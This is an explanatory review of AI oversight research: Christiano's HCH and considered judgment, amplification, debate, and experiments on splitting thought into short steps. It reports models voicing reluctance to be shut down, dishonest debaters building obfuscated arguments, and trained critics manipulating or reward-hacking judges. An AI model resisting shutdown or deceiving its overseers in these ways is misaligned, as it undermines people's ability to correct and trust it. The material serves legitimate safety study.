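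Two of the experimental setups resemble the stopping rules from the first section. In one, the researchers requested a certain amount of reasoning, which is roughly a fixed budget. In the other, the model decided when to stop, as in self-ended deliberation, and the researchers compared the shortest and longest of five attempts at the same question. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently with length when the models decided when to stop. In their longest attempts, the models tended to try every possible arrangement and doubt sound deductions. This suggests that a very long deliberation can be a sign of trouble, though it doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors, because a model that gets lost early may write more as a result.

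The tasks above had known right answers. The researchers also asked the models about their own survival, for instance how they would feel if their developers unplugged them in favour of a better system. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. With no extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its own survival. With the longest allowance, it often described a reluctance to stop but questioned whether the reluctance was real. These answers can't be scored as right or wrong, but testing Sonnet 4 only on short reasoning would have given a wrong picture of its answers after long reasoning.

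However, the same models stayed accurate at greater lengths on standard arithmetic tests, and on most of the other safety questions their answers showed no clear trend. The models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for questions about sound whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers trained it with rewards for the reasoning process, longer reasoning helped, and accuracy peaked at 76.5%. When they also penalized wasteful reasoning, accuracy reached 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens. So how long a judge should deliberate depends partly on how well the judge uses the time, and that may be true of Hugh as well.

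### Checking a machine's work

A real overseer will often spend the extra time checking an answer that an AI has already given. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Barber, Karahalios and colleagues, 2019) describes online experiments on whether waiting for an algorithm's answer helps people judge it. As the title indicates, people assessed the algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. The delay may let them form their own view before they see its answer. If so, the order of events matters as well as the total time, and Hugh might do better to think about the lease before he hears Arthur's recommendation.

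Those users were judging how reliable an algorithm was. An overseer's task is quite different, because the AI may have learned in training to make convincing mistakes, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier. Everyone judging a given kind of answer in that experiment had the same time limit, so we can't tell from it how many more mistakes people would have caught with an hour instead of three minutes.

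### From minutes to years

In these studies of people, the longest window with a stated limit is eight minutes for one question. An afternoon of four hours is thirty times as long, and fifty years is more than three million times as long. In eight minutes people recall facts, do sums and look things up, but over years they also have new experiences, lose old friends and may come to want different things. A later section covers studies that follow people's values over years, which bear more directly on such changes.

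The experiments also favour questions with known answers, because researchers can then tell whether extra time helped. Hugh's question about the lease has no known answer, but researchers could still test whether his one-hour answer predicts his one-week answer. Evans and colleagues point out that their method works for judgments of taste and usefulness as well as for facts. In a third task, they had researchers read machine learning papers and judge how useful each one was for their own work. That is much closer to what an approval-directed agent would need to predict, but too few volunteers took part for the team to use the results.

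## How can many short stretches of thought stand in for years?

Christiano proposes getting years of thought from an overseer who never works for more than a few days by letting the overseer consult copies of himself. The overseer, Hugh, works on a question and hands any part that is too much for him to another copy, who may do the same. No copy has time to become a different person, but together the copies can think for longer than humans have existed. Christiano first described this as a person with an oracle and later as a tree of people.

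### A few days and an oracle

Christiano defines a person's considered judgment on a question as the answer they would give after a few days if they could also consult their own considered judgment on any other question. That sounds circular, so his essay on Arbital sets it out more carefully. In its setup, a man called Hugh sits at a computer that holds a question Q in a file of at most one gigabyte. He can reason, write programs, run experiments, call a friend, or put any question to a black box called J, which answers at once. After a few days he writes his answer to Q in a new file. Everything except Q and J stays fixed, as if the same few days were repeated with a different question and box.

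R^J stands for the answers Hugh gives with J's help. If Q is whether to sign the ten-year lease, Hugh might ask J what the roof will cost over ten years and whether his landlord tends to go to court. Since he can use J as often as he likes and ignore it when its answers are bad, R^J should be at least as good as J. Someone could then give Hugh a new box that produces the R^J answers, and he would presumably do better again.

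J reflects Hugh's considered judgment when J = R^J. The box then already gives the answers Hugh would reach with its help, so further reflection doesn't change them. (A later section discusses whether an overseer could use this kind of stability to decide when to stop.) Hugh spends only a few days on the lease, but J's estimate of the roof also comes from a Hugh who had a few days and a box, and so do the answers he relied on.

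The oracle gives Hugh more thought but no new evidence, so his considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars is worthless unless he has measurements or can get them within a few days. Christiano doesn't think this matters much for an AI that asks Hugh what to do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment.

### Why a stable answer exists, and why there may be several

It isn't obvious that any J satisfies J = R^J. Suppose Hugh asks J a yes-or-no question and then gives the opposite of J's answer. No J that gives a definite answer can match him.

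Christiano avoids this problem by letting J answer at random. If J says yes with probability p, contrary Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal when p = ½.

The same holds however Hugh uses the box. His probability of saying yes is some function r(p), and a small change in p changes r(p) only slightly, because he can consult J only so many times in a few days. The graph of r is therefore an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where r(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to all of Hugh's questions at once. The one-gigabyte limit helps by making the number of possible questions and answers finite. So there is always at least one randomized J that reflects his considered judgment.

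There may be many values of p for which r(p) = p. If Hugh just copies J's answer, r(p) = p for every p, so any box will do. If he asks J three times and goes with the majority, r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which equals p at 0, ½ and 1, so a box that always answers no and a box that always answers yes would both count as his considered judgment.

In Christiano's worst case, anyone who reads a certain answer V also answers V to their own question, so it spreads like a virus. A box that replies V to everything would then be stable. He thinks this is unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions without help and wouldn't answer V to those. He worries more about bad answers that spread through only part of a network of related questions.

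The circularity can also help Hugh. Suppose he wants the best plan and has a one-in-a-million chance, ε, of finding it himself. He searches, asks J for the best plan, and keeps the better of the two. If J gives the best plan with probability p, Hugh ends up with it with probability r(p) = ε + (1 − ε)p, which equals p only when p = 1. The stable box therefore always gives the best plan, although Hugh alone would almost never find it. Christiano calls this approach dangerous because "best" means best in Hugh's eyes, and such a powerful search may find a plan that is very persuasive but wrong.

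Christiano's main remedy is to spend the extra thought on checking. Before each step, Hugh can ask J whether the step might introduce an error, and before reading an answer, he can ask whether reading it would mislead him. If no amount of checking were enough, Christiano would restrict Hugh to questions that never lead back to themselves.

### Humans consulting HCH

In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), the box becomes a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. Yudkowsky suggested the name HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH was the best precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he said it had plenty of problems.

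Rafael Harth points out in the comments that HCH is a family of schemes, HCH(h, t), where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. HCH(Hugh, one day) could differ a great deal from HCH(Hugh, ten minutes). Harth also spells out the convention that time stops for a copy while he waits for an answer to a question, so waiting uses up none of his t.

The Arbital version of *Humans consulting HCH* describes an AI that looks for the output HCH would score highest. Christiano calls this "essentially abstract approval-direction", which connects it to the approval-directed agents of the earlier sections. He expects it to choose good actions, but nobody can train an AI on the scores, because nobody can run HCH to get them. He therefore defines versions that people could build. In one, HCHᴾ, a program P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ can't be more capable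 than P, however many imaginary people the definition mentions.

As in Christiano's scheme with the log, the program learns from sample questions that a real person works through. It also answers that person's sub-questions, so a few days of human work stand in for a whole tree. Christiano noticed that if the sample questions are random files, nearly all are gibberish, and a program could get 99.999% of them right while failing on every question that makes sense. He proposes having the program also predict which questions will come up in use, and drawing the sample questions from those predictions.

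One reason to keep t short is the time it takes to collect real examples. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) reports that Christiano's simulated people work for only a day because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. A thousand examples would take one person under three years at a day each, and 83 years at a month each.

### How the questions run out

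Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments on Christiano's essay that the tree is useless if Hugh passes his question on unchanged. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh will do the same, and nobody ever works on the question. Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever he can and otherwise asking only questions smaller than the one he received.

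Chess is a clear example. Asked whether White can force a win from some position, Hugh lists White's legal moves, usually about thirty, and asks a copy about each resulting position. He answers yes if any of those positions is winning for White. A copy who gets a position with Black to move checks whether White still wins after every reply. A copy who gets a checkmate reports it. Each answer is right if the answers about the positions one move later are right, so correct reports of checkmate lead to a correct answer to the original question.

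Chess games can also return to an earlier position, so a question can lead back to itself. As with the yes-or-no box, the copies could then agree on any answer, even though the right one is a draw. Hugh can prevent this by asking whether White wins within 100 moves, so that the next copy has to consider only 99. Christiano accepts that HCH has no unique meaning when questions lead back to themselves. He says that if one of the possible solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

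Another commenter, Vaniver, gives a less tidy example. Hugh has to prove a mathematical conjecture and can't, but he could if he had three smaller results, or lemmas, A, B and C. A copy of Hugh assigned A finds that he would need Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy assigned Aa sees how to prove it. The copies pass proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure back up the tree. Because copies on different branches don't talk to one another, thousands of them may prove the same lemma.

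Unlike a chess question, a lemma has no number attached that goes down at each step. Christiano tries to supply one in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines producing questions at random by various methods. Half the time he produces a question, thinks about how he would answer it, and picks one of the sub-questions that come up. If μ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with Q, then the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so likelier questions are simpler. "When did the bank fail?" could come up in answering hundreds of larger questions, which makes it likelier, and therefore simpler, than most of them.

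Suppose each question has 16 sub-questions. Then a sub-question counts as simpler than its parent if nobody who saw only the sub-question could guess the parent with a probability above 1 in 32, so each split has to lose about five bits of information about the parent. Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects a better one. Whatever the definition, he needs every question to break into strictly simpler ones until the copies reach questions too simple to split.

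Given such a foundation, the whole tree can do a surprising amount even though each step is short. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proved results of this kind in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. He models a person who can solve any problem whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n² or n³, but nothing harder. A tree of such people can solve problems whose running time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

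Each copy in the proof handles one step of a long computation. When asked for the computation's state after step i, he asks other copies about step i − 1, applies the rule for a single step, and reports the result. The copy who gets step 0 knows the starting state. Even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has at most 31 digits, so nobody has to read a long question. If the copies can also pass one another pointers, which are references to stored text of any length, the tree can settle every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle given unlimited time. Christiano calls that version strong HCH.

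Readers of the proof warned against taking it literally. A theorem about running times describes how effort grows with the size of a problem, but a real person has a fixed amount of effort. Multiplying a trillion numbers is easy in the theorem's sense, though Hugh could never do it. The result also assumes perfect answers at every point, which no physical machine could supply for problems this hard. The copies in it do little but follow the rules of a computation somebody else designed, a problem the next section discusses. So the proof removes one reason to think that short steps must fail, but it doesn't show much about whether a real Hugh could split up a question like the lease.

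### Three million years, one day at a time

A commenter on Christiano's essay, cousin_it, asked what HCH could do with limited resources. He proposed one day of thought per person, ten questions each to the level below, and ten levels. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

If each person in the tree thinks for one day, that adds up to about three million years of thought. With b questions per person, n levels, and time t for each person to think, total thought is t × (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1). Adding levels quickly makes up for short steps, as these totals for ten questions per person show.

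| Levels | People | Total thought at one day each | Total thought at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 111 days | 4.6 days |
| 6 | 111,111 | 304 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | 3 million years | 127,000 years |
| 12 | 111,111,111,111 | 304 million years | 13 million years |

Cutting the time per step, t, from a day to an hour divides the total thought by 24, and adding two levels multiplies it by 100. So a designer can always get more total thought by adding levels, whatever t is. But adding levels can't produce a copy who understands something that takes longer than t to understand.

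The shape of the tree matters as well. Nine in ten of these people are on the bottom level, where they have one day, a small question and nobody to ask. The man at the top has to write ten questions and understand ten answers, so in an eight-hour day he has at most 48 minutes for each question and its answer. If everybody sends out all ten questions at once, the longest chain of thought from top to bottom is ten days. If each question depends on the previous answer, the days run one after another for three million years, although the man at the top doesn't experience the wait.

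Christiano told cousin_it that a tree of this size is "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies can use pointers. He added that it depended on the person, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for somebody at each level of the tree, and got no answer in that thread.

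Christiano did address calculus in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, where he argues that people can divide up anything they can write down formally. One copy can hold the definition of a derivative, and another can check whether a line of algebra follows from it. In his view, intuition lets a fluent person quickly reach conclusions that the formal rules would also reach, but much more slowly, and the tree has enough time to use the rules. This is a decent answer for checking a proof or working out what a known theory implies. It is less convincing for general relativity, where somebody first has to come up with the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and it isn't clear which copy would do that or when. Nobody has run a tree close to this size, so the estimate remains one informed person's guess.

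### How short is too short?

If t were one second, no number of levels would help, because Hugh couldn't finish reading the question. Christiano thinks there is a threshold somewhere above that. In the considered-judgment essay on Arbital, he says that a four-year-old with an oracle for the child's own considered judgment would probably answer a question about political economy no better than with a first reaction. He says the same would be true of him if he had a few seconds for each answer.

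The child fails partly because it doesn't think to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" An adult does, but needs time to use the reply, and Christiano thinks a few days are enough for that. He calls a judge universal if they are capable enough that more help can lead them to a good answer on any question. In chess, the four-year-old would play terribly even with the oracle, while an adult who followed the procedure above would play perfectly.

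Christiano also recognizes that there may be no threshold. In that case, the child's failure is evidence that adults fail too, only on harder questions, and a wiser version of us might conclude that the process was fine but we weren't clever enough to carry it out. Even then, he thinks our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than we are.

Yudkowsky doubts that a day is above the threshold. He imagines copies who know only arithmetic and can get as far as understanding algebra in their one day. He can't see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that rests on calculus and can't be explained by an everyday metaphor. Christiano answered that people with only a short time would still eventually converge on good enough answers, and suggested settling the matter by experiment.

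One reader of that exchange put the threshold between half an hour and a week. Christiano had asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The reader thought they probably could, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match even one week. He reasoned that anyone who joins a long project has to absorb what the others have learned, and guessed that this would take a day or two with a good summary. If it takes two days, a person with a week has five left for new work, and a person with one day can't finish the summary. Vaniver feared that even a week might be spent entirely on catching up.

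In Christiano's view, nobody needs to absorb the whole summary. One copy can handle one part of a theory and a second copy another part, while a third knows only that the theory has to satisfy both. If that works, the threshold could be well under a day. But if some ideas are useful only to someone who has the whole idea in mind at once, t has to be at least as long as it takes to learn the largest of them.

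Mistakes may also set a threshold, as Christiano suggests by comparing the tree to a computer built from unreliable parts. Checking helps only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and three copies vote independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and votes among such groups lower the rate further. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. So if Hugh is so rushed that he is wrong more than half the time, each layer of voting makes the answers worse. Copies of one man also aren't independent. *Universality and security amplification* makes this point about persuasion, where an argument that fools one copy will fool ten who hear it.

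Christiano later tried to define the property exactly in *Towards formalizing universality*, which treats as open whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Roughly, a team is universal if, for any computation, an onlooker would trust the beliefs of a version of the team with somewhat more resources over the computation's. For example, if the onlooker learns that the team puts the chance of rain at 70% and a weather program's estimate is 40%, the onlooker also puts it at 70%, and keeps siding with the team whatever else they learn about the two sets of beliefs.

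The definition gives no figure for t, and it is awkward to apply to a restricted Hugh. Christiano expects that people shown arbitrarily complex material would behave badly, so he would limit what each copy sees. But the limit removes know-how that Hugh can use only on large inputs, such as a sense of how the parts of a whole contract fit together. From the unrestricted Hugh's point of view, the restricted team then knows less than he does and isn't universal. Someone would have to judge the team from a more limited point of view and explain why that point of view is good enough to rely on. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, "but it's definitely subtle".

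## What is lost when thought is cut into short steps?

A tree of copies can do millions of years of thinking in total, but that helps Hugh only if the copies reach conclusions as good as those he would reach by thinking for years himself. People who expect the copies to do this well often give the example of choosing a house.

### A house hunt

Suppose Hugh decides to buy a home instead of renting. He is willing to live in any of 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and he wants to check 30 things about each neighbourhood, such as safety and prices (the numbers are only illustrative). Given enough time, he would visit every neighbourhood. At an hour per check, that would take 270,000 hours, or 135 years of full-time work.

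If Hugh has many copies of himself, each can make one check on a neighbourhood and report to another copy, who forms an overall view of it. Other copies then compare the 9,000 neighbourhoods two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, and Hugh learns the winner after 14 rounds. Nobody works for more than a few hours.

The example suits the tree because the pieces barely affect one another. Street crime in one city has no bearing on house prices in another. Hugh's taste is harder to split because some copies have to decide how much quiet is worth giving up for a garden, and unless they all decide alike, the winner depends on who judged which match. A single Hugh who had visited forty neighbourhoods might also have discovered that he didn't care about gardens after all. Copies who have each seen one neighbourhood can't discover that, though a designer who worries about drift may be glad that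 they can't.

Defenders of HCH need only claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. They don't claim that the team would exactly match one long thinker. For an approval-directed agent, this means that the question "How good is the action the AI proposes?" must be one that can be broken into sub-questions small enough for one copy to answer. Defenders also point out that a person who lived for 10,000 years might not end up with good judgment either.

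### What a day is too short to learn

Calculus has rules that people can write down, but some skills don't. Someone who has negotiated leases for ten years may sense that a clause is odd before knowing why, and nobody can pass that sense in a note to a copy that has only one day to work. A thousand copies could instead compare the clause with those in other leases. That would often be better than instinct, but the tree has to work this way even when Hugh would rather trust the instinct.

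Someone also has to find a good way to split the problem, and good ways to split a new problem are rare. People can divide very complicated work, as they do on car assembly lines, but the designers of those lines know what the finished car looks like and have years to arrange the steps. Requests also lose meaning when people put them into words. Well-meaning programmers regularly build the wrong thing even after a long explanation, because it didn't quite match what the customer had in mind.

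Hugh also has to judge the answers he gets back. If he can't tell a good structural engineer from a confident fraud, he probably can't tell who else could, so asking more copies leaves him with the same problem. Defenders reply that Hugh could give the question to several rival teams of copies, who would criticize one another and spend over 99% of their effort on checking. No company could afford this, and a company's staff have interests of their own, whereas the copies all want what Hugh wants.

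Critics answer that even small start-ups where everyone has the same goal have trouble coordinating. They add that if no one in the tree asks some crucial question, Hugh can't see the omission in its answer unless he already knew the question. One Hugh thinking for fifty years could also miss a question without noticing, but he would be relying only on his own judgment, which he has to rely on anyway, while the tree adds new ways to go wrong.

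### Reading freely or reading ten words

Christiano would limit what each copy reads as well as how long it thinks. William Saunders argues in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the plan depends on the limit on reading. Iterated distillation and amplification is Christiano's method for building something like HCH. A person works with AI assistants, a model learns to imitate the whole team, and the person then works with copies of that model.

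Saunders describes two overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can only receive messages from a fixed, finite set. He can pass longer material to other copies of himself but can't look at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders worked out roughly how much one message could contain in each case.

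| What the overseer sees | With 10⁸ possible messages | With 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The third row is the easiest to check, because two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ combinations. Typical English allows more words within the same limit, because most word combinations never occur in it. Either way, a low-bandwidth Hugh couldn't read one clause of his lease in a single message.

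A time limit can't do the same job. At 250 words a minute, Hugh can read nearly 4,000 words in a quarter of an hour, and a blackmail threat or a seductive bad argument may take only fifty. A short step keeps Hugh from changing slowly over months, but it does little against a message that changes him in ten seconds. If Hugh got only ten words, he could safely think about them all day, at least as far as the message is concerned.

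In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. He hopes the copies can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, so that no copy ever reads an attack. If the set of possible messages is small, people can also check them all in advance. At a minute each, 100 million messages would take about 830 years of full-time work, which a thousand people could finish in ten months. Checking 10³⁰ messages at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

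This kind of safety limits how much Hugh can use his own judgment. Since the set of messages is finite, someone could write down his response to each one and use the resulting table in his place. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of such tables could do a job should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could. The people who prepare the responses then have to do much of the thinking, and they have to know how to split up hard philosophical questions before the system runs. A high-bandwidth Hugh could read a summary and use his common sense.

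The copies also lose some know-how because of the limit. Christiano accepts that they would translate a sentence worse than a person who can read all of it, and suggests that they learn to use human translators safely. For pictures, he tried a game in which two players argue about what an image shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear is two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge looks at. He thinks the honest player can win quite easily. If so, the tree could recognize a cat, though in a very different way from a person looking at one.

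Saunders also gives an example of a split that is dangerous in itself. The copies might divide "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" The answer would be an action optimized for a rough model of Hugh's values, which brings back the goal-directed agent that Christiano wanted to avoid. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after working through the low-bandwidth version. He warns readers who find the high-bandwidth version plausible not to count Christiano's confidence as further support, because that confidence was mostly in the low-bandwidth version.

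### How one bad answer spreads

Saunders points out that a larger tree has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going bad, by accident or because an enemy slipped a harmful message into the material. In a tree of 111,111 copies, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one goes bad. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion, about 1,100 would.

One bad copy can then corrupt others. He might ignore his question and reply that the man at the top urgently needs to know something else, and attach an argument. If the copy who asked finds the argument compelling, he passes it up. Each level chooses which messages to pass on, so the top receives the ones that the copies find hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true. This can happen even when every copy means well. From the bottom of a ten-level tree, a message has to get past nine readers. If each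 had an independent 50% chance of believing it, it would get through once in 512 attempts on average. Copies of one man aren't independent, so the real chance is probably much higher.

Letting the copies run experiments would help them catch false claims about roof tiles, because they could test the tiles. It would help much less with claims about what Hugh ought to value, where a corrupting argument could do the most damage.

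### Ten minutes per programmer

The research group Ought ran experiments in which people split up the thinking on a problem. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes one of them. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing programs. One simple puzzle is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a shared program, then handed both to somebody new.

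The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. So the relay did poorly for the effort, although that effort was spread unevenly, and 15 of the puzzles never got more than five players.

The longest chain had 41 players. One wrong line stayed in the program until the end, because finding it meant understanding both the puzzle and the program, and nobody could do that in ten minutes. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that the next person would know what to skip.

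Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment hadn't been particularly informative, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software might explain the failures. Practised players would probably do better. The relay also differs from HCH because everyone worked on the same puzzle in sequence instead of each answering a smaller question. But in the 41-player chain, the faulty line was on the screen for every player who came after it, which shows that handovers can fail even when nobody forgets to write anything down.

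### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tried a more tree-like arrangement. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw only one step, either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

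The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, and with passing marks set to keep out false claims, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 55% when people saw only the claim. But Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, and accuracy at another plausible setting was 59%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the experiment couldn't show whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

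One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could fit teenagers. The full review made clear that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the experts struggled to find a single short quotation that showed this. Reading the full review, which was about 5,000 characters long, would have taken a few minutes and corrected the mistake. Adding more judges with 200-character quotations probably would not have. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, because a reviewer can praise a film over two paragraphs without saying in any one sentence that it is good.

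Ought expected that larger trees, with room for explanations as well as quotations, would handle such cases. They may, but both experiments suggest that a designer who divides a task needs to know beforehand which parts depend on one another.

### Conclusions with no visible flaw

A harder problem appeared when somebody was trying to mislead the judge. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who wins. The systems can break an argument into steps, pick one step to dispute, and repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. A debate therefore follows one path through a tree of reasoning, whereas HCH would work through the whole tree.

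In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that had to contain a mistake somewhere, though neither debater knew where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. A quick test proves the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge can learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

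A dishonest debater can argue for a wrong answer using claims that each look reasonable. The debater picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for that claim, and then picks another. After ten independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, and the debater can use it to support the wrong answer.

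To the judge, an honest argument, in which every step anyone checks is right, then looks like a dishonest one in which almost every step is right. If one step in 10,000 is false, checking 100 at random finds it only 1% of the time. Raising the judges' standards doesn't fix this, because honest arguments are long too. The partial honest arguments in the physics debates already had around 30 steps, and if 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all are true is only 74%.

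Barnes and Christiano think the problem limits Christiano's amplification method as well as debate. An ideal tree could put a copy of Hugh on every step, but any real system has limited computing power and must rely on branches it never visits. They also connect the problem to unwritten expertise, arguing that experts are often right to be 90% confident when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. If the copies demand such an argument anyway, the expert has to produce something long and unfamiliar, and may no longer be able to spot a mistake in it.

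### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. One AI, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

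If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show that any one of them is too low. The proof shows that Bob can always choose probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does, so on average she gains almost nothing by lying.

This protection can make a correct argument lose. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true, and Bob puts each at 99%. He is off by only one percentage point each time, but the conclusion drops to 37%. If she instead has 100 independent pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to hold, the same small errors hardly matter. Brown-Cohen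 and colleagues accept that correct but unstable arguments can lose, as erring on the side of safety. An early version of the paper had a mistake in the main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which the 2026 version corrects.

This deals well with dishonest arguments, but Barnes and Christiano also wanted a way to recognize long honest ones, many of which are delicate. The case for signing a lease may be stable, since several separate advantages can support it, but a philosophical argument about what Hugh should care about may be a single chain in which every step has to be correct.

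Recent experiments with trained debaters show that a judge can benefit from hearing both sides, though they don't test such long arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic could object to each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

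Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words protected the judge from this manipulation, as Christiano had hoped a small limit on reading would. But it also kept the critic from explaining subtle points, which deprived the judge of some useful information. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

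Whether the judge is a person or an AI also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was no more accurate overall after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate helped when the judge's initial view was right and hurt when it was wrong. Any working version of HCH would use AI imitations of Hugh, so evidence that real people reason well in small steps may not carry over to it.

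### Teams of AI agents

Developers now regularly split long tasks among several AI agents, which gives a rough practical test of the tree. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams improve with size on short, fixed tests, reaching 89% with five agents on one set of programming problems. On tasks that need many steps of interaction, coordination overhead and the spread of errors matter more. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) reports that on a planning task whose steps must happen in order, every team arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than one agent alone. The same paper argues that a handover in such a task is worthwhile only if it brings in a new observation or ability. Copies of Hugh have no new abilities, but they can make new observations, as they do in the house hunt.

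*MiroFlow* (2026) describes a failed handover in which one agent misread a low-resolution image and the next accepted the conclusion because it had never seen the image. A single agent still had the image and could go back and correct itself. The team did better than the single agent on two other sets of tasks, so the loss depended on how closely the steps were linked. Some apparent gains from teamwork may also come from a larger budget. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team on reasoning questions when both had the same budget.

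Splitting can also work very well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a fresh agent, which no single agent comes close to doing. In the paper's simple model, a single agent's error rate rises as its task gets longer and then levels off, while each handover within a team adds errors. In the simplest case, one-step agents do better on long enough tasks only if the single agent's error rate rises by more than one handover adds. If it rises from 1% to 4% and each handover adds 2 percentage points, splitting eventually does better. If each handover adds 5 points, a single agent is better at any length.

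Boredom and forgetting might increase when a person thinks for years, and some designers would count drift as a problem too. Nobody has measured these problems, or what is lost by cutting thought into short steps, for the kind of question an overseer has to answer.

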